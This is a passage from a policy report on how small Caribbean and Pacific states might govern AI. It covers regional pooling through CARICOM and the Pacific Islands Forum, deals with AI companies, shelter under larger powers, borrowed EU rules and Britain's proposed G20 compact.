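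An AI unit in the Pacific should therefore not depend on fees for individual tests. Ministries with little money would put off requesting tests, and the unit's income would fall in years when governments bought few new systems. Fixed contributions from members, topped up by donors for several years at a time, would be safer.

### The Forum's split and its repair

The Forum nearly broke up in 2021 over who should run it. In February, its leaders chose Henry Puna, a former prime minister of the Cook Islands, as secretary-general by nine votes to eight. Micronesian governments had backed Gerald Zackios of the Marshall Islands, believing that an informal understanding made it their turn. Within days, the Marshall Islands, Palau, Nauru, Kiribati and the Federated States of Micronesia announced that they would begin to leave.

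The Suva Agreement of June 2022 offered Micronesian members a way back into the Pacific Islands Forum. It rotated the post of secretary-general among Melanesia, Micronesia and Polynesia, and promised Micronesia the next term, a regional office and the headquarters of the Forum's ocean commissioner. Kiribati still withdrew that July but returned in early 2023. Baron Waqa, a former president of Nauru, became secretary-general in 2024. Micronesian members attended the 2025 meeting (Pacific Islands Forum, 2025), and Palau hosted the meeting that endorsed the AI principles.

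The dispute was about status and jobs rather than a particular regulation. Spolaore found that unions rarely pay unhappy members to stay. The Forum compensated Micronesia with posts and offices instead of money, and any member can see whether it has received those. This spreads the organisation over more islands, which raises its rent and travel costs.

Governments planning an AI unit should therefore settle where it will be, who appoints its director and how the post rotates before they discuss testing methods. They could also give the unit its own agreement and budget to keep it at some distance from the Forum's politics. All five departing states belonged to the tuna alliance, which kept selling fishing days throughout the split, and a separate AI unit could similarly keep working while leaders quarrel.

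### Australia and New Zealand as members and donors

CARICOM has no member as dominant as Australia is in the Pacific Islands Forum. Australia and New Zealand together have about 33 million people and far more money than the other 16 Forum members. For many years they paid most of the members' regular contributions to the Forum's secretariat. They also finance roads, clinics, police training and undersea cables in the countries they negotiate Forum texts with.

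Australia's membership of the Pacific Islands Forum is partly an advantage on AI. Australia has a safety institute and is preparing a law on frontier developers. Its officials could ask developers that report an incident to Australia to notify other Forum members at the same time, which would take Australia very little effort. Australia's interests are also closer to the islands' on AI than on climate change, because it has a large coal industry to protect but no leading frontier developer.

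But the Forum works by consensus, so a rich member can weaken a text it dislikes. At the 2019 meeting in Tuvalu, Australia resisted strong language on coal, and the final statement was milder than most island leaders wanted. Australia's role in the 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga, which made the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone, was more mixed. It proposed the treaty and helped bring it about, but insisted that each country could decide for itself whether to admit foreign ships carrying nuclear weapons, because it wanted to keep its alliance with the United States. An Australian-backed AI framework might likewise be strong on testing but cautious about anything Washington opposed.

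Competition with China could also affect the framework. Australia paid for most of an undersea cable to Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands after the Chinese company Huawei had been in line to build the Solomons' link. In 2022 it financed most of the Australian company Telstra's purchase of Digicel's Pacific mobile networks. Australia may therefore want the region to avoid Chinese AI models, although some are cheap or free and several island governments have close relations with Beijing. A rule against a model should depend on what testers find in it, and the framework could support this by applying the same tests to American and Chinese products.

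China has influenced Forum texts too. In 2024 the Forum withdrew its communiqué and reissued it without a reference to Taiwan after a Chinese envoy objected. Ligaiula (2026) reports in a second article from Koror that leaders approved new procedures for drafting communiqués in 2026 and welcomed progress on a review of the region's institutions. The review may affect which organisation becomes responsible for the AI framework.

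Donors can stop paying when they disapprove of a government's choices. In 2025 New Zealand paused NZ$18.2 million in aid to the Cook Islands because of agreements the Cook Islands had signed with China. Relations have since improved. *Prime Minister concludes 55th Pacific Islands Forum Leaders Meeting* (Cook Islands Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced NZ$17.5 million from New Zealand and an intended US$50 million from the United States for a port. An AI unit that depended on a single donor would face the same risk, and its staff might hesitate to publish test results that embarrassed the donor or one of its companies.

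The islands would be safer with several donors and a written guarantee that the unit can publish its results without the donors' approval. They could also agree on their priorities before the full Forum meets, as the tuna alliance does without Australia or New Zealand. Refusing Australian help altogether would be a poor choice, because no other Forum member has comparable experience of testing frontier models.

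### The two regions compared

| | Caribbean | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Final report of the CTU's AI Task Force, July 2026 | Pacific Digital and Artificial Intelligence Technology Principles, September 2026 |
| Political approval | No announced decision by the heads of government | Endorsed by Forum leaders |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Responsible body | Not chosen; the task force suggests an existing one | The Forum for the framework; no testing body named |
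| Money | No costed plan; donor programmes exist | No dedicated budget reported; donors fund related work |
| Next step | A decision by the heads, possibly in early 2027 | Leaders consider a governance framework in 2027 |

The Pacific is ahead politically, because its leaders have endorsed a text and set a date for the next one. The Caribbean has done more of the preparation. Its task force has identified which members lack working data laws, suggested terms for public contracts and worked out what a regional standard should cover, while the Pacific has not yet turned its principles into instructions officials could follow.

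The two regions could therefore save each other work. The Caribbean task force already recommends that regional bodies seek mutual recognition of standards with the Pacific Islands Forum. A sensible first project would be a common test for medical chatbots. Each region would supply questions in its own languages, and both would publish results in the same format. Neither would have to wait for a treaty, and the Pacific could try out its principles on a product before leaders vote on the framework.

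## Acting alone or relying on a larger power

A government that does not want to wait for its neighbours can write its own AI rules, make a deal with an AI company, rely on a larger power or join a coalition with richer countries. Several small states are already trying these options, and some have moved faster than CARICOM or the Pacific Islands Forum.

### National action

Singapore has done the most on its own. In 2022 it put S$50 million (about US$36 million) into a research centre on trustworthy technology at Nanyang Technological University, and in 2024 it made the centre its AI safety institute. The money also paid for other research, but it would cover more than 15 years of running costs for the 15-person testing unit budgeted earlier.

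Few small states could copy this. Singapore's economy produces over US$500 billion a year, several times as much as all of CARICOM. By 2024, according to IMDA, Singapore had retrained 243,000 people in technology skills, more than the population of Saint Lucia. Google and OpenAI run regional business from Singapore, so they have reason to cooperate with its officials. Even from this position, Singapore has mostly chosen voluntary guidelines and testing over binding rules for developers. IMDA also promotes the industry it regulates, which saves staff but means the same officials have to both court AI companies and judge them.

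The Cayman Islands, which has 89,000 people, offers a better case for the smallest states. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein describes leading the AI part of the territory's digital strategy. She wants to teach its financial regulator and its ombudsman to handle AI within their existing jobs, and the territory does not plan to create an AI regulator. She argues that small governments can move faster because all the relevant decision-makers can meet in one room, try a rule, and revise it within months.

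She contrasts this with the European Union, which set aside roughly €1 billion to implement its AI Act and still fell behind. Only eight of its 27 members had named a single point of contact for the Act. In May 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

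Deasey-Weinstein is probably right that small governments can decide quickly, but she does not describe a completed trial. St Vincent and the Grenadines is also small, yet it has not brought its 2003 privacy law into force. The Cayman Islands has a rich financial industry and an experienced regulator, and Britain handles its defence. Her method also involves some pooling, since the network of advisers she has built includes Malta's AI coordinator, the leaders of Singapore's national AI programme and the Isle of Man's digital agency.

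National action works best on a government's own use of AI, where market size doesn't matter. In July 2026 Malta created a council to oversee AI across its public administration (The Malta Independent, *Government establishes Artificial Intelligence Governance Council*, 2026). Bhutan, with fewer than 800,000 people, told IMDA that it was developing a language model for its national language, a language that large developers have little reason to prioritise.

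Funding can be a problem even for fairly rich governments. Cyprus approved an AI strategy in November 2026 with clearer responsibilities and stronger safeguards, but according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus approves its AI strategy. Now it must fund it* (2026), the government extended a key deadline and left the main costs to a later plan.

### Deals with AI companies

Governments have also begun to negotiate with AI companies one at a time. The table lists the main deals that small states have announced since the start of 2025. The details for Estonia come from Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription*, those for Iceland from The Next Web (2026), and those for Trinidad and Tobago from Gibbs's *Trinidad and Tobago signs agreements with US companies* (2026).

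| Government | Announced | Company | What the company offers | What the government offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | February 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for 20,000 secondary pupils | A national programme for AI in schools |
| Iceland | 2025 | Anthropic | Its Claude models for teachers | A trial in the school system |
| Malta | May 2026 | OpenAI | A year of ChatGPT Plus for everyone who completes a course | An undisclosed payment, the course and identity checks |
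| Trinidad and Tobago | July 2026 | Hummingbird AI Holdings; Ernst and Young | Groundwork for large data centres | A framework for cooperation |
| Jamaica | November 2026 | Undisclosed investors | A possible economic zone with an AI data centre | Approval to explore the project |

Malta's deal is the most ambitious of the consumer agreements. OpenAI (2026) calls it the first to offer ChatGPT Plus to a whole country. By early November, about 50,000 people had applied for the course and 32,000 had completed it. No regional body has trained as many people in AI so quickly. At the normal price of US$240 a year, subscriptions for those who completed the course would cost about US$7.7 million, or about US$138 million if all 574,000 residents qualified.

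Malta's government will not publish its contract with OpenAI, citing commercial sensitivity, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. A minister offered to let one opposition member of parliament read it in confidence. Emerging Europe notes that nobody has said who will pay after the first year, and that the terms for storing users' prompts and training on them are not fully public. It also quotes the AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais comparing the offer to the free credits that cloud companies use to lock customers in. Estonia protected itself somewhat by opening talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

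OpenAI's announcement describes access and training but no right for Malta to test models or receive incident reports. Malta can partly rely on EU law for these protections, while an island outside the EU would need to write them into its contract. A larger country may not get firmer promises. In November, Chile, with about 20 million people, signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI that commits neither side to any investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*).

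Small states have some bargaining power in these talks. A developer can offer its product to an entire small country cheaply and then show the result to larger governments. But this power fades quickly, because the tenth national rollout is worth much less to OpenAI as advertising than the first.

The Caribbean data-centre projects differ because they would put valuable property in the region. Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, described a multibillion-dollar zone that could become the country's largest private investment, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Holness sheds light on AI infrastructure MOU* (2026). A government can attach conditions to building permits and tax concessions, and a court can seize buildings if the owner ignores a fine. However, a data centre's owner may simply rent space to developers and have no control over their models. The Jamaican project would also have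 its own electricity and water, which would spare the public supply but leave the government with fewer services to withhold.

Jamaica's opposition wants the government to publish the memorandum and present it to parliament (Jamaica Gleaner, *Opposition calls for disclosure of AI infrastructure MOU*, 2026). The government replied that it had not reached a deal with the investors (Jamaica Gleaner, *AI plans under scrutiny*, 2026).

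It is too early to tell whether such deals weaken joint bargaining, because neither CARICOM nor the Forum has begun to bargain with AI companies. Secret contracts could weaken it by keeping Barbados from finding out what Jamaica paid and asking for the same price. A government that receives free licences may oppose a joint condition that would annoy its supplier. Trinidad and Jamaica could also weaken joint bargaining by outbidding each other on tax breaks for data centres.

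Governments can reduce these risks without giving up the deals. Each contract could let the government show the terms to its regional partners, last no more than a year or two, and be replaced by a joint contract if the region negotiates one. Publishing a contract would also help the neighbours, who could use it as a starting point for their own.

### Shelter

The Icelandic political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson argues that domestic measures cannot fully make up for small size. Small states therefore seek shelter, which means protection and services from larger states or international organisations. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018), in *The Theory of Shelter*, distinguish three forms:

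- Political shelter is military or diplomatic backing, along with international rules that restrain stronger states. The abstract of *A theory of shelter* also includes help with administration.
- Economic shelter includes loans, investment, access to a larger market and a shared currency.
- Societal shelter is the flow of people, education, ideas and technology from larger societies.

Shelter can lower the risk of a crisis, provide help during one and fund recovery afterwards. For AI, this might mean a warning about a flaw before criminals exploit it, investigators during an attack and engineers to restore damaged systems.

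The provider usually wants something in return. Iceland joined Western sanctions on Russia, which responded with sanctions of its own in 2015. Russia had been buying about a tenth of Iceland's marine exports. Iceland's government considered dropping its support for the sanctions but kept it because the country depended more on the United States and Europe than on Russia. Membership of organisations also takes up officials' time, which is scarce in small states.

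A larger power can also withdraw its protection. The main example in *A small state in world politics* (Thorhallsson, 2018) is the United States, which closed its military base in Iceland in 2006 against Iceland's wishes. When Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, the US central bank refused it the emergency currency arrangement it had given the other Nordic countries. Thorhallsson concludes that an international organisation may be more reliable than a single protector, because members share the cost of helping and find it harder to break common rules. He adds that a small state needs some expertise of its own in case its protector does not help.

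Iceland is only one case, and it recovered quickly without joining the EU. Thorhallsson and Steinsson also count a relationship as shelter only if the small state gains more from it than it loses. By that definition shelter is always worthwhile, so a government cannot use the theory to judge whether a particular offer is good.

AI could make shelter less dependable because the same flaw may affect the protector and the protected country at once. In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, suggested that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the country's welfare ministry. If a similar attack hit London and Bridgetown on the same day, British specialists would probably deal with London first.

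### Borrowed rules

Copying the EU's AI Act gives a small state outside the EU little protection. Malta and Cyprus vote on EU law, and the European Commission supervises large developers on their behalf. A Caribbean country that copied the text would have neither benefit, and it would have to follow every later change in Brussels. A country that had copied the Act's original timetable would have had to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, more than a year before the EU.

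Iceland is in between. Through the European Economic Area, it adopts most of the EU's single-market law without a vote. Thorhallsson found a similar problem in foreign policy. Officials told him the EU invited Iceland to support its declarations without prior discussion and with too little time to respond.

Borrowing selectively from the Act is cheaper. A health ministry could require a supplier to hand over the technical documents it prepared for European regulators, and parliament could adopt some of the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring by governments. Neither would require a body that certifies AI systems.

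The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, offers a treaty instead. Its convention on AI requires governments to keep public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and gives them more freedom in how they deal with private companies. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. The parties review how the convention is applied together, so a small state that joined would take part. But a country that did not help to draft the treaty can join only after it takes effect, and only if every party agrees to invite it. The convention provides no testers or investigators.

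### Larger protectors

The United States could offer small states the most, since it has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. Its agencies may learn of a dangerous flaw in an AI system before anyone else. But it objects to foreign rules on American technology companies, so it would be a poor ally for a small state in a dispute with one of them.

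Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download, and nobody can take back a copy that a ministry runs on its own computers. Closer help from Beijing would be difficult for the Caribbean and Pacific states that recognise Taiwan. Choosing between the two powers is also risky. *Sustaining Development in Small Islands* (Bishop, Bouhia and colleagues, 2024) lists competition between great powers as one of three threats to small island states' viability, along with climate change and the backlash against globalisation.

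Tuvalu has a shelter agreement with Australia that could affect its choices about AI. Under the Falepili Union, a treaty in force since 2024, Australia promises help after a natural disaster, a pandemic or military aggression, and lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year move there. In return, Tuvalu needs Australia's agreement for any security arrangement with others, including on cyber security and telecommunications infrastructure. If Tuvalu wanted a foreign AI company to protect its government networks, Australia could probably object. Tuvalu gives up considerable autonomy under the treaty, but a country threatened by rising seas may reasonably consider that worthwhile.

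Britain has made the most specific offer of help with frontier AI. Burnham said he was opening the UK AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement does not specify who qualifies or who pays. Caribbean governments have long-standing ties to Britain, and CARICOM could apply on behalf of all its members.

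### Coalitions with middle powers

An article on the OECD website argues that mid-sized economies should build frontier AI together. Training a model is a large fixed cost, like writing a book, whereas running it is like printing copies. Countries could therefore share the training and each run the model for their own citizens. The article also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

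A small state with little money or computing power to contribute might still gain a say in a joint AI project. CERN, the European physics laboratory that the article uses as a precedent, charges members according to national income and gives each of them one vote. Partners in an AI project run on those terms could set safety rules for its model without persuading a foreign company.

The coalition would have difficulty keeping up with the leading developers. The article estimates that American companies announced over US$300 billion of AI investment in 2025, compared with the more than €20 billion that the EU had committed to AI computing. People in Samoa would probably keep using ChatGPT if the coalition's model were worse. A shared model would therefore be more useful for sensitive government work than as a replacement for commercial services, and coalition members would still need rules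 for those services.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, prefer many overlapping coalitions to a single global authority. They expect allies with similar interests to cooperate most closely, and groups with wider membership to agree on less. Overlap also provides a backup if one forum fails. But each new forum needs a delegate, which burdens small ministries. According to a UN count that Deasey-Weinstein cites, 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

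### The Manchester Compact

Britain will lead the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
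4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Small states would benefit from most of this, especially the second aim, but an agreement is far from certain. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. He has to deal with American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), which cites Politico. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). This may make Britain less persuasive,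 because it will be asking others for commitments it has not yet written into its own law.

Small states have unequal access to the G20. The European Union and the African Union are members, so Malta and Mauritius have an indirect voice through them. No Caribbean or Pacific organisation has a seat, but the host can invite guests. In 2022 Indonesia invited Suriname as chair of CARICOM and Fiji as chair of the Pacific Islands Forum. Britain could do the same as host in 2027. Guests usually arrive after officials have negotiated most of the text, so an invitation to the preparatory meetings would help small states more than one to the leaders' summit.

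The compact could also let other countries sign later, but they would have to accept a finished text. Small states could gain from it without signing if developers promised to notify any government whose systems or citizens an incident affects. CARICOM and the Forum could ask Britain now to include that promise, and repeat the request at the UN's AI dialogue in New York in May.

If the United States refuses to join, the other governments could still agree on common terms for their own markets. A compact that included the EU, Japan, India and Brazil would cover far more customers than any group of small states could.

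### Cost, speed, influence and autonomy

The table compares the alternatives with regional pooling. Its entries are judgements for a typical Caribbean or Pacific state.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Influence over developers | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional pooling | About US$150,000 a year each for a testing unit with fifteen members | Months for advice, years for common laws | Modest | Shared with neighbours |
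| National action | A few salaries, or tens of millions of dollars for an institute | Months, if capable officials exist | Very little beyond public contracts | Full |
| Company deal | Low at first, uncertain at renewal | Months | Limited to the contract | Falls as people come to depend on one supplier |
| Shelter | Little money, but concessions on other matters | Fast for advice, slow for treaties | Depends on the protector's own interests | Reduced |
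| Wider coalition | Mainly diplomats' time | Years | Large if the developers' home governments join | Mostly kept, with little say over the text |

Many of these options can be combined. Each government needs at least one or two officials of its own to act on a regional unit's advice. Britain could train the regional unit's staff, so that its help would reach all the members and leave them with some expertise if Britain later withdrew. A regional body could also send one delegate to the overlapping forums and report back to all its members.

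Some commitments that a state makes on its own or to a larger power can conflict with pooling. A government that has signed a secret or exclusive contract with one developer cannot fully join a common purchasing scheme until the contract ends. Tuvalu might need Australia's consent before letting a regional unit help secure its networks. If one CARICOM member copied the whole EU Act while another promised data-centre investors light regulation, they would find it hard to agree on a regional standard. Members could avoid such conflicts by telling one another about these commitments before signing them.
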